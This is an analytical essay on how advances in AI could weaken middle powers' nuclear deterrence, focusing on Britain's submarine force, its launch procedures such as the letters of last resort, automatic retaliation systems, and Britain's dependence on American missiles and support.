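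Two days later the NSA disclosed a more urgent problem with cryptography already in use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

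The companies did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). RSA and elliptic curves are used in public-key methods, which let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line.

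### What this means for a launch order

A navy doesn't need public-key methods to reach its own submarine, because it can put matching codes on board before the boat sails. Gower's description of identical code sets at both ends suggests that Britain does this, although the ciphers are secret. If so, the December discoveries probably don't affect the firing message.

Fearon suggests going further by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Such codes can be strictly unbreakable. If the sender adds a random digit from the table to every digit of the message and never uses the same table twice, an intercepted message is equally consistent with every possible original of the same length, so a more intelligent machine could not decode it either. A separate random code can show that the order is genuine. An attacker guessing a ten-digit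 code has one chance in ten billion, however good its mathematics. It could still steal the tables or jam the signal. Printed tables cost almost nothing, so they are as practical for Britain, France and Israel as for the United States.

The discoveries matter more for the software and communications that surround the launch message than for the message itself. Software suppliers use public-key signatures to prove that updates are genuine, and officials and engineers use public-key methods to talk to one another. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later. That traffic could include old repair schedules or descriptions of transmitters. The agency also told operators to set priorities for equipment they cannot update, a familiar problem for navies that keep submarines for nearly forty years.

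The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that Britain learned of the encryption weakness from its American partner through classified channels, but would not identify the algorithms affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A hostile state with the lead in AI would not have warned Britain.

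Rumours of a break could also do harm, because some are difficult to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. Checking a subtle speed-up like the AES result takes expert attention, even with a computer-checked proof. A middle power needs enough of its own cryptographers to tell a real break from a bluff.

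### Can a middle power afford the air gap?

Fearon's main reply to the cyber threat is the air gap, which means physically separating a system from other networks. Nuclear weapons systems are already air-gapped to a significant degree, and Fearon expects states to make this separation much more rigorous as AI improves.

Small states have an advantage here because they have less to isolate. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Britain has one kind of weapon, four boats and one base. An enemy would also have to study Britain's command system from scratch, since the nuclear states' systems are technically dissimilar, according to *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019).

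Even an isolated system needs new software, spare parts and maintenance from outside. Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose controls had no internet connection. Fearon mentions it as an example of how a cyber attack might disable weapons themselves, and thinks the damage would probably be temporary, though rebuilding could take a long time. Britain or France could check each update on separate equipment, but this would take money and skilled staff. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses. The warning was not specifically about the nuclear force, but the navy draws on the same pool of engineers and suppliers.

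The best tools for checking software may also belong to the AI leader. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from all foreign nationals, and the company responded by disabling access to them, the Miami Herald reported. Even some NSA analysts lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A British team searching its own command software for flaws could suddenly lose its tool partway through. Keeping a model on British machines, even a weaker one, would be safer because no ally could switch it off and the secrets would stay in the country.

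An air gap does not protect a command system from the people who work inside it. Fearon admits to having no answer if AI learned to brainwash or extort those people, or the leaders themselves, and adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world. Ordinary blackmail is possible without any such advance in AI. Britain requires two people to handle the launch message at every stage, so an attacker would have to corrupt both. A small force has fewer people to vet, but an attacker also has fewer to study, and the government has fewer replacements if it begins to doubt someone's loyalty.

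## Launch on warning, predelegation and automatic retaliation

A government that fears losing its submarine, its leaders or the link between them can change its launch rules instead of its equipment. Under launch on warning, it would fire as soon as sensors indicated an attack, before the missiles landed. Under predelegation, it would authorize subordinates in advance to fire in stated conditions. It could also build a system that orders retaliation once the leaders are dead. New rules cost far less than new submarines, and a government could adopt some of them within weeks.

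Launch on warning, predelegation and automatic retaliation make a mistaken launch more likely. A nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when its leader orders a launch and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one demand usually undermines the other. A code lock that stops a rogue captain from firing also stops a loyal one whose government was destroyed before it could send the code. Britain leans towards "always" on its submarines, whose crews can fire without a code from London, while France leans towards "never".

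### Firing before the missiles land

Launch on warning suits a state whose missiles are in silos and cannot be moved. Pimpale notes that an attacker has to defeat it either with weapons that arrive too fast for the state to launch in time or by disabling the warning system.

To launch on warning, a small state would need satellites to detect the heat of missile launches, radars to confirm them, weapons that could leave within minutes, a leader whom staff could reach at any hour and, above all, time. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for checking a warning and deciding at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and at under ten against hypersonic gliders, which steer around sensors. Suppose detecting and confirming an attack takes three minutes, reaching the leader two, and sending the order and firing four. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has 21 minutes to decide. The leader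 has only one minute if they take ten, as a missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine might.

AI could recover some of that time by recognising a launch faster. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. He also worries that operators would trust it too much. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training.

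Launch on warning would do little for Britain, whose hidden submarine can wait until enemy missiles have landed. The rule could save only the missiles on boats in port, and the navy would have to keep those boats crewed and ready to fire from the dockside within minutes. It would not help against the greater danger, a torpedo fired at the submarine on patrol, because no radar will detect it. Britain also gets much of its warning from American satellites, so if the United States were the AI leader, Britain would be relying on the potential attacker's sensors.

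The nearest equivalent for a submarine would be a standing order to fire if the boat itself came under attack. When HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant collided in 2009, the French navy at first thought that its boat had hit a drifting container. A captain under such an order might have mistaken the collision for an attack and fired.

France has more to gain, because its Rafales can take off on a warning and, unlike missiles, return if the warning proves false. But the aircraft would have to stand ready with their warheads loaded, which risks accidents. In 1966 an American bomber collided with its tanker over Spain and lost four hydrogen bombs. If Israel keeps its warheads in storage in peacetime, it could launch on warning only by giving up an arrangement that makes accidents unlikely.

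### The price of a false alarm

During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, relied on his own judgement and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A government that automated his job would lose that check, and a government whose officers had learned to defer to the machine might lose it too.

Nobody knows how likely a false launch is. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be

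1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

If all nine nuclear states ran the same risk independently, the chance would be about 36%.

Whether launch on warning is justified depends on how likely the state thinks an attack is. Suppose the policy adds a 0.1% annual risk of a false launch, and that a false launch would be as disastrous as an enemy attack because the other side would probably retaliate. A government that puts the risk of attack at 0.05% a year could not justify the policy even if it prevented every attack. A government that puts the risk at 2% a year would come out ahead if the policy prevented more than one attack in twenty.

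An AI leader might be able to create false warnings, which would change the odds that an alarm is genuine. A government is most likely to believe a warning in a crisis, when an enemy has most reason to fake one. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year. If the risk of a real attack in peacetime is 0.1% a year, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If the government sees a 10% chance of attack within the month during a crisis, an alarm that month has about a 55% chance of being genuine.

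The leader would usually rather cause a stream of false alarms than provoke a launch against itself. If it faked one a week during that crisis, the chance that any given alarm was genuine would fall to about 2%, and a sensible government would stop acting on them. The real attack would then look like another fake. A single false alarm could also frighten a navy into sending its remaining submarines to sea, past any drones waiting to follow them. A third country might fake an alarm to make two of its rivals fight.

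### Authority handed over in advance

Predelegation requires subordinates whom the leader trusts and weapons that they can physically fire, but no sensors. Giving more people the authority to launch raises both the chance that one survives to use it and the chance that one misuses it. For example, if each commander independently had a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 0.01% chance a year of firing wrongly, ten commanders would provide a 99.9% chance that at least one survives, with about a 0.1% chance a year of a wrongful launch.

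| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of a wrongful launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |

Predelegating launch authority to five commanders instead of one greatly increases survivability. Raising the number from five to ten adds very little more and doubles the risk of a wrongful launch.

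Britain has predelegated nuclear release authority before. According to Gower, the Prime Minister, nominated ministers and, in the last resort, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command held the authority to release nuclear weapons until submarines took over the deterrent in the late 1960s.

Pakistan may face a harder version of this problem. It has short-range nuclear missiles meant to stop an Indian armoured advance, and officers near the front might lose contact with their government before they could fire the missiles. Pakistani officials say the National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, keeps central control of every weapon. Pakistan has not published a full doctrine, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Authority would keep that control if Pakistan were losing a war.

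Britain's version of predelegation is the letter of last resort. Each missile submarine carries an identical handwritten letter from the Prime Minister in a safe within a safe, according to Forces News. The captain is to follow it if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. As far as the public knows, the letter can give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under American or Australian command if possible. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, presumably wrote the current letters. The Cabinet Office has a record of the options but refuses to release it, as Pashby found in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders options* (2026).

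The letters work without any warning system because the captain acts after the attack and can take days to confirm it. They also remove much of the reward for killing the government or silencing its transmitters. The formula for the odds of retaliation includes c, the chance that the order arrives. Without the letters, an attacker that permanently blocked every order would reduce c to zero. If it thought there was a 50% chance that a letter told the captain to retaliate, c would be 0.5 instead. The chance of at least one warhead landing would then be 47% if the submarine was safe and defences stopped nine warheads in ten. The attacker can't improve its estimate by spying on current plans, because only the Prime Minister is supposed to know what the letter says.

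Thin Pinstriped Line's *the bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that Britain's letters of last resort matter far less than people assume. That is surely right in most crises, but the letters would matter a great deal against an enemy that could cut London off from its submarine, and such an enemy could exploit their weaknesses.

A British submarine captain who hears nothing from London cannot easily tell whether the country has been destroyed or only a transmitter, and might open the safe holding the prime minister's instructions while the government was still alive and negotiating. That possibility should make an attacker wary of cutting communications. The attacker could instead try to stop the captain from opening the safe by faking signs of normal life, such as civilian radio broadcasts. The navy can guard against this by telling captains to trust only messages that carry a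 valid code.

The letters also seem to cover only the death of the government. A state with an AI lead that captured or blackmailed a Prime Minister could have the submarine recalled with genuine codes, and the captain would have no reason to open the safe. If the United States were the attacker, the option of joining the American navy would hand it the submarine. A Prime Minister could easily avoid this by writing a different letter, which nobody else would see.

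France would have to change its weapons or its procedures to copy the British arrangement, because French crews need a code to arm their warheads. It would have to send the code to sea with the captain, which would remove the code's protection against a rogue launch.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The best-known automatic system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. On most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, it would detect a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Officers still had to carry out the order, so Perimeter was only partly automatic.

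An automatic retaliation system has one advantage over launch on warning: it responds only after nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's soil. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths do not need to act on a doubtful radar signal. Nuclear explosions are also much harder to fake than missiles on a radar screen.

A state with a decisive AI advantage might kill a government with drones or conventional missiles instead of nuclear weapons. An automatic retaliation system that relied on detecting nuclear explosions would then not respond. Its designers could close that gap by having it launch whenever it lost contact with the government, but then a power cut, a software fault or a cyber attack on the communications network might start a nuclear war. British submarine commanders, who carry letters of last resort, also have to interpret silence, but they can keep listening,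 wait and question whether the government has been destroyed.

North Korea has gone furthest in publicly committing to automatic retaliation. Its law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers its command system. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as a warning against a strike to kill the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have rehearsed. Because the command system need only be endangered, not destroyed, the law might permit a launch while Kim Jong Un was still alive, or even in response to a cyber attack. "Automatically" need not mean by machine, since officers could carry out the plan.

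The constitution that North Korea revised in March 2026 is more cautious than the 2022 law. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority" to the state's nuclear command organisation. Some newspapers confused the two texts. International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* describes a constitutional "dead hand", but the automatic clause comes from the 2022 law. Pyongyang did not publish the revised constitution until November, as Reddy reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026).

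Analysts differ on how much has changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it highly probable that Article 89 only makes existing war plans public. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats it as a possible shift towards looser control, because North Korea had never mentioned delegation before and now has mobile launchers that could lose touch with Pyongyang. Both readings could be true. Kim wants absolute control, so it is doubtful that he would delegate before he had to.

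Whether the automatic retaliation mechanism exists may hardly matter for deterrence. South Korea's plans include precision strikes on North Korean launchers and leaders. Since the 2022 law, any government in Seoul has to consider that killing Kim might trigger a missile launch instead of preventing one. North Korea gets this benefit with little extra effort, and with an arsenal that Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts at 60 to 100 weapons.

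### Who would be tempted to automate?

Horowitz argues that a state confident in its second strike has no reason to accept the risks of automation, but one that doubts it could retaliate may think the gamble worthwhile. In his view, this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in nuclear decisions, while Russia, weaker in conventional forces, has pursued uncrewed nuclear weapons. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might also be drawn to automation. He expects autocrats to be more willing than democrats to automate, because a machine will not refuse an order. He presents all this as theory, since there is almost no evidence yet.

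Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly think, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet system as a precedent. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that no politician would surrender the most important decision of their life, and that dictators would be the least willing. This is persuasive for a machine that assesses a crisis and decides whether to start a nuclear war, which Britain and France have pledged not to build. It is less persuasive for a system that acts only when the leader is dead, because a dictator who sets one up keeps control of the decision while alive and may deter enemies from trying to kill them.

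Britain currently fits Horowitz's claim. It trusts its submarine to survive and relies on four handwritten letters. If an AI leader learned to track the boat, British confidence would fall, and the claim implies that automation would start to look attractive. But automating the launch order would only make the order more likely to arrive, while the main weakness would be the submarine's survival. If the submarine had only a 5% chance of surviving and the defences stopped nine warheads in ten, increasing the chance that the order arrives from 90% to 100% would raise the chance of retaliation from 4.4% to 4.9%.

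Rendall and colleagues' warning about quick triggers applies more directly to Britain. A Prime Minister who believed that the submarine would be sunk by tomorrow would have a reason to fire today, even without automation. Shortening the notice to fire from days to minutes would make firing the same day possible, and would also remove the time in which someone might discover that the report of the threat was false.

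A state with one submarine at sea, such as Britain, might be more tempted by uncrewed vessels carrying nuclear weapons than by other kinds of automation. Several of them would help Britain by giving an attacker more targets to find. Horowitz notes that such vessels could stay out for months and might make retaliation more reliable for countries with few launchers, but he doubts that most countries would accept the loss of control. An uncrewed boat would need standing instructions for when its radio link failed, and nobody on board could judge whether the silence meant that Britain had been destroyed.

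## Britain's reliance on American missiles, software and servicing

A naval officer familiar with the system told The Economist, for *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026), that Britain can launch its Trident missiles "completely independently", without even using GPS satellites. But it depends on American companies to make and service the missiles, and many warhead parts also come from the United States. Simon Case, Britain's top civil servant from 2020 to 2024, wrote in *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning* (2026) that no other major power depends on a foreign country for the long-term viability of its nuclear forces.

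If an American government fell out with Britain, it could let Britain's submarine force decay by withholding spare parts, though this wouldn't disarm a submarine already on patrol. Britain would have to find a substitute before the force became unusable.

### How the arrangement began

Britain and the United States worked together on the first atomic bombs, but the United States stopped sharing its nuclear secrets in 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. *British nuclear weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the British government knowingly exaggerated the yield of one bomb, which was only 0.3 megatons. The tests and the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite in October 1957 still helped persuade Washington that Britain was worth working with.

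Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons information and materials under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Its central clause, which the physicist Norman Dombey quotes in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, has each side share classified information when "the communicating party determines" that the other needs it to improve its weapons. The country that holds the information decides whether to share it, so an American government could slow British warhead work without breaking the treaty.

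President John F. Kennedy agreed at Nassau in December 1962 to supply Prime Minister Harold Macmillan with Polaris missiles for British submarines. Macmillan assigned the force to NATO but kept the right to use it alone if supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered Charles de Gaulle the same deal. According to Dombey, de Gaulle refused because he thought France could not trust the United States and had to make its own nuclear decisions. Britain and the United States signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in 1963 and extended it to Trident in 1982.

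The United States has used this supply as leverage. The National Security Archive records that the Nixon administration linked its help to wider access to Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and that Washington brought up the island again in the Trident talks.

In November 2024 Britain and the United States made their 1958 agreement permanent. Until then, part of it had come up for review every ten years, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament objects that Parliament has lost its regular chance to examine it. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) notes that the agreement is difficult to terminate, but the United States could still ignore it or threaten to.

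### What America supplies

The table gives the best public estimate of how long Britain could manage without each American contribution, though most have no published figure.

| American contribution | How long Britain could go on without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and their servicing | A few years, or perhaps a decade or more | Press estimates |
| Fire control, the computers that prepare a missile for launch | No public figure; probably until spares run out | Inference |
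| Non-nuclear warhead parts | No public figure; until the parts already fitted wear out | Inference |
| Tritium, a gas that boosts the warhead's yield | Nearly 20 years for 40 warheads | Arithmetic, if Britain can refill them itself |
| Help with the next warhead | Present warheads would have to last longer; a new one takes 17 years | Government review of 2013, contested |
| Shared design of the missile compartment | Indefinitely, once Britain has built the submarines | Inference |
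| Missile test range | Until Britain needs to test something new | Inference |

The missiles are the most pressing problem. Britain collects them from a common pool at Kings Bay in Georgia and returns them every few years for Lockheed Martin to service. The Economist reckons that if cooperation ended, Britain could keep one boatload at sea and another ready to relieve it, perhaps for a few years. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* gives a longer estimate but no source for it.

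How long Britain's missiles would last after a break with the United States depends on how many it held at the time and when each was due for servicing. If it had 16, each needing servicing every six years, and the due dates were evenly spread, half would be overdue after three years, leaving one boatload of eight. If it had 32, it would be down to eight after four and a half years.

A missile overdue for servicing might still work. If neglect cut each missile's chance of working to 50%, a submarine carrying eight missiles with five warheads each would still have a 99.6% chance that at least one missile worked. Neglect would matter much more against strong defences. If they stopped 99% of warheads, the chance of at least one getting through would be 33% with eight missiles in good condition but only 18% with neglected ones. These figures assume that the missiles fail independently. A shared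 fault that only the manufacturer knew how to fix would be much worse.

Less is public about fire control. *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise Dependency Atlas* (2026), an anonymous compilation from open sources, describes Britain and the United States as sustaining it jointly. The Atlas is a weaker source than the other accounts, but no better one is public. The fire-control computers would still work if American support ended, but Britain would have to repair them and fix any software faults alone.

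Sources disagree about how much of Britain's current warhead, Holbrook, is British. It derives from the American W76, and both have to fit the same re-entry shell. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, told The Economist that to his knowledge Britain had never designed a modern thermonuclear weapon on its own. A British official insisted that it could if it had to. An insider said that the United States makes essentially all the non-nuclear components, and the research group Nuclear Information Service counted 955 non-nuclear parts sent to Britain between 2020 and 2023. Lewis believes those parts may include the ultralight gels that carry radiation from the first stage of the bomb to the second, which he thinks only the United States can make.

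Britain also relies on America for tritium, half of which decays every 12.3 years. If Britain has the equipment to purify the gas and refill warheads, it could top up some warheads with tritium from others. The tritium in its 120 operational warheads would then keep 40 fully supplied for about 19 years.

Britain's dependence is growing with its next warhead, Astraea. Britain is developing it alongside the American W93, which Los Alamos National Laboratory expects to have ready by 2034. Astraea will use an American aeroshell. Neither country carries out nuclear explosions any more, so designers must certify new warheads with computer models, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The *Atlas* reports that Britain uses American data and an American site in Nevada for this work. The British official told The Economist that "we've got what we need out of them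 on Astraea", which suggests that a break with America now would do less harm than one a few years ago.

The two navies also designed a common missile compartment for Britain's next submarines, the Dreadnought class, and America's Columbia class. Britain won't need American permission to use the compartment once the boats are in service. But it is designed around American missiles, so any British or French replacement missile would have to fit its tubes, or Britain would have to alter them.

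### What an American lead in AI would add

Lockheed Martin builds Trident, and Britain and the United States test it together, which would give American engineers a head start in telling British warheads from decoys. The joint work is documented, but it is conjecture that an American government would use this knowledge against Britain or give a third country defences good enough to stop British missiles. The United States has a strong reason not to share such defences, because they would probably stop American Tridents too.

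Withholding missile support would not help the United States much in a crisis lasting weeks, because missiles already at sea would still work. It would be more useful in a long dispute over trade, bases or access to technology. Diego Garcia is a precedent for that kind of bargaining, although there is no publicly known case of the United States cutting off missile support to Britain.

A lead in AI could make the threat take effect sooner. The estimate of a few years assumes that today's missiles remain good enough. If AI let Russia or China improve their defences within a year, Britain would need new decoys or software almost at once, and American engineers know the missile best. Britain might also have less to offer in return. John Walker, a former British arms control official, told The Economist that America's weapons laboratories had valued British scientists as a third opinion when Livermore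 and Los Alamos disagreed. AI systems might one day provide that third opinion more cheaply, though nobody has shown that they do.

Tinline (2026) writes in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology, but in ways that reduce its customers' sovereignty. There is no public evidence that any American AI model is part of Britain's launch system, but these models could easily be used in related work, such as planning refits, analysing sonar recordings and checking software. The order in June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw its newest models from foreign nationals shows how suddenly Britain could lose them. A British submarine could still fire the next day, but refits that already overrun might take even longer. Tinline thinks that Britain can develop its own military AI without giving up its autonomy or the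 alliance.

Some people fear that the American-supplied software contains a hidden switch that could block a launch. UK Defence Journal states that no lock-out or veto exists, but outsiders can't inspect the code. A large AI lead would make a concealed flaw easier to plant and harder for British engineers to find. Planting one would carry considerable risk for the United States, because its own submarines use closely related systems and discovery would probably end the alliance. Britain could limit its exposure by keeping each boat's software unchanged for long periods, so that an American government that turned hostile would have no recent update in which to hide a flaw.

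### Dependent or independent?

Dombey calls the British force dependent on the United States. He sees no need to replace Holbrook and points out that nobody in Britain chose the specifications of the American warhead that Astraea will follow. *The Future of Britain's WMD*, an earlier study that opposed replacing Trident, quotes Admiral Raymond Lygo, a former head of British Aerospace, as expecting the nuclear relationship "to tie the UK to US policy". Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative former security minister, argues in *Nuclear powered sovereignty* that Britain can no longer assume the American guarantee will hold.

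British governments reply that only the Prime Minister can order a launch. The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026) refers to the "independent deterrents" of Britain and France. *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (West, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Defence calls Astraea a sovereign warhead. UK Defence Journal argues that critics confuse long-term support with immediate control.

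Both sides describe the same force accurately. Control over launch is what matters against Russia or China while the United States is friendly or has only recently turned hostile. If Washington stayed hostile for a decade, the critics would be right. Guo Xiaobing, writing in the Chinese military's newspaper, argues in *英国持续推进核力量建设* (2026) ("Britain Keeps Building Up Its Nuclear Forces") that a serious split between London and Washington would expose the fragility of the British force. An enemy that believed this might wait for such a split before testing Britain.

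The case for keeping Britain's nuclear relationship with the United States rests partly on its value to Washington. In *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, Kwong (2026) urges the United States not to underestimate what it gains. In *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, Hoell (2026) writes that an enemy of NATO has to consider that Britain or France might fire even if the United States hesitated, and that destroying one ally's weapons would leave another's intact. NATO formally recognised this benefit in 2016. That benefit would be worth less to an American government whose AI could disarm Russia without help, so the argument is weakest in the situation where Britain would most need it.

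Analysts also disagree about how likely a break is. The Council on Geostrategy, in *Rebuilding the ladder*, considers fears of American abandonment exaggerated, since Washington has done nothing to suggest it will withdraw its nuclear protection from NATO. Chatham House considers continued reliance risky and recommends staying close to Washington for now while exploring substitutes with European allies. Other American allies face the same choice.

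### What the alternatives would cost

| Option | When | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing Trident in Britain | No public date | "Extraordinarily expensive", according to a former official | American missiles |
| French missiles in British submarines | Possibly sooner than a British missile | No public figure | France |
| A British ballistic missile | Decades | More than £100 billion for all the infrastructure, according to Dominic Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser | Little |
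| A British air-launched nuclear weapon | 24 years for a cruise-missile warhead, by the 2013 review | No public figure | American aircraft, if the F-35A carried it |
| F-35As with American bombs | Mid-2030s | Part of current defence plans | American aircraft, bombs and permission |

In *Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It's time to change that*, the Liberal Democrats want Britain first to learn to service its Tridents and then to build its own missile by 2042, when they say the present ones will need replacing. They say only that this would cost "billions" over two decades. Cummings's £100 billion is a claim rather than a costed plan, but it gives a sense of scale. Spread over fifteen years, it would come to about £6.7 billion a year, or 11% of the roughly £60 billion Britain spent on defence in 2024–25.

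That would come on top of a nuclear programme that already strains the budget. Case writes that nuclear forces will take 20–25% of British defence funds over the coming years, compared with 13% in France and 8% in the United States. Chatham House put Trident at about 6% of the defence budget in 2023, but Case's figure is broader, covering the whole nuclear enterprise, including attack submarines, and the cost of repairing decades of neglect. Case's comparison still suggests that de Gaulle's refusal has not ruined France financially. But France spread its spending over sixty years, and Britain would have to catch up in much less time.

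French missiles might be the quickest way to replace Trident if they could work in British submarines. Chatham House warns that the two systems have different technical foundations, and that a French president might oppose sharing, as Marine Le Pen has. In 1990 France offered to share the design of a warhead for a French air-launched missile, and British officials kept the idea as "one we might revert to later", according to research by the historian James Jinks reported in The Economist. Dombey notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid one recognised nuclear state from helping another.

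Proposals for a second British system are usually meant to let Britain answer a limited Russian nuclear strike without firing Trident. In *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* (2026), Wyn Bowen of King's College London argues for a smaller nuclear weapon under full British control. The Council on Geostrategy wants an air-launched weapon, which would also leave Britain with a nuclear force if an attacker found its submarine, provided that the aircraft had time to disperse. The Economist points out that a Trident warhead is too big for a cruise missile and would not withstand the different stresses of its flight, so Britain would have to design a new one without explosive tests. By the 2013 review's estimate, a warhead started in 2027 would be ready in 2051, though a crash programme would probably be quicker.

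Britain would need American consent to use the nuclear bombs its planned F-35As would carry. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy twelve of the aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, returning the Royal Air Force to a role it gave up when it retired its last nuclear bomb in 1998. The aircraft would carry American B61-12 bombs, which Bowen notes will stay in American custody until Washington releases them. The planes would add to NATO's options against Russia. Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reported in July 2026 that the government was still working out how many aircraft and how much refuelling the role would need.

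### The government's position in late 2026

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government is spending heavily on the parts of the force that Britain builds or repairs itself, while keeping the American missile. The Defence Investment Plan, published in June before Burnham took office, set aside more than £63 billion for the nuclear programme over four years, according to UK Defence Journal. On 30 July the Prime Minister's Office announced £8.4 billion for the new submarines (*Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode*, 2026). In August the Ministry of Defence promised £15 billion for the warhead programme during this Parliament. Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026) notes that the new warhead, Astraea, will remain compatible with the American Trident missile. In November the ministry signed an £8.7 billion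 contract with the engineering company Babcock to get submarines back to sea faster (Cazalet, *UK MoD signs GBP 8.7 billion nuclear submarine maintenance contract*, 2026).

The Babcock contract could do more for deterrence in the next few years than a British missile, because a shortage of working submarines already threatens the patrols. But it does not reduce Britain's dependence on Kings Bay. When Keir Starmer was Prime Minister, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, pressed him in Parliament to choose between leasing new American missiles and building British ones. Starmer replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work.

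Cooperation with France is moving faster. Britain recently took part in a French airborne nuclear exercise, and on 10 November the two governments agreed to expand technical cooperation and begin using each other's trials facilities. They already share a French laboratory for studying how warhead materials behave under extreme pressure. Access to more French sites could eventually replace some of the work Britain does in the United States, but neither government mentioned sharing missiles or warhead designs.

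## When the AI leader is an ally: closer alignment or deterrence in all directions

Britain relies on the United States for its missiles because it expects the two countries to remain friends, while France built its own partly in case its friendship with the United States ended. The two governments drew opposite lessons about depending on an ally from the Suez crisis of 1956.

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Britain and France invaded that autumn under a secret plan with Israel. The Soviet government hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. US President Dwight Eisenhower also opposed the invasion, and his government held up the International Monetary Fund money that Britain needed to support the pound. Britain stopped within days, and France could not continue alone. Britain had tested an atomic bomb four years earlier, but this did not protect it from an ally's financial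 pressure.

Afterwards Britain worked to regain American trust, while France sped up work on its own bomb and tested it in 1960. Hoell lists influence over America among Britain's motives for acquiring nuclear weapons, and autonomy among France's.

### A force aimed at nobody in particular

De Gaulle told French officers in November 1959 that France needed a force that could act anywhere on earth, because an enemy could destroy France from anywhere in the world. In a December 1967 article for the *Revue de Défense nationale*, General Charles Ailleret, the chief of staff of the armed forces, turned this reasoning into a doctrine he called defence *tous azimuts*, or in all directions. Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l’atome* describes the drawing at the top of the article, which showed France as a hexagon surrounded by lightning bolts.

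Ailleret had led France's atomic tests, and *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa* (2021) ranks him third in French defence policy, behind de Gaulle and the defence minister, Pierre Messmer. He argued that nobody could know who would threaten France in twenty years. He thought a permanent alliance might drag France into someone else's war, and that in a war between the superpowers either side might want French territory. He concluded that France should not name an enemy and should build thermonuclear missiles that could reach any country.

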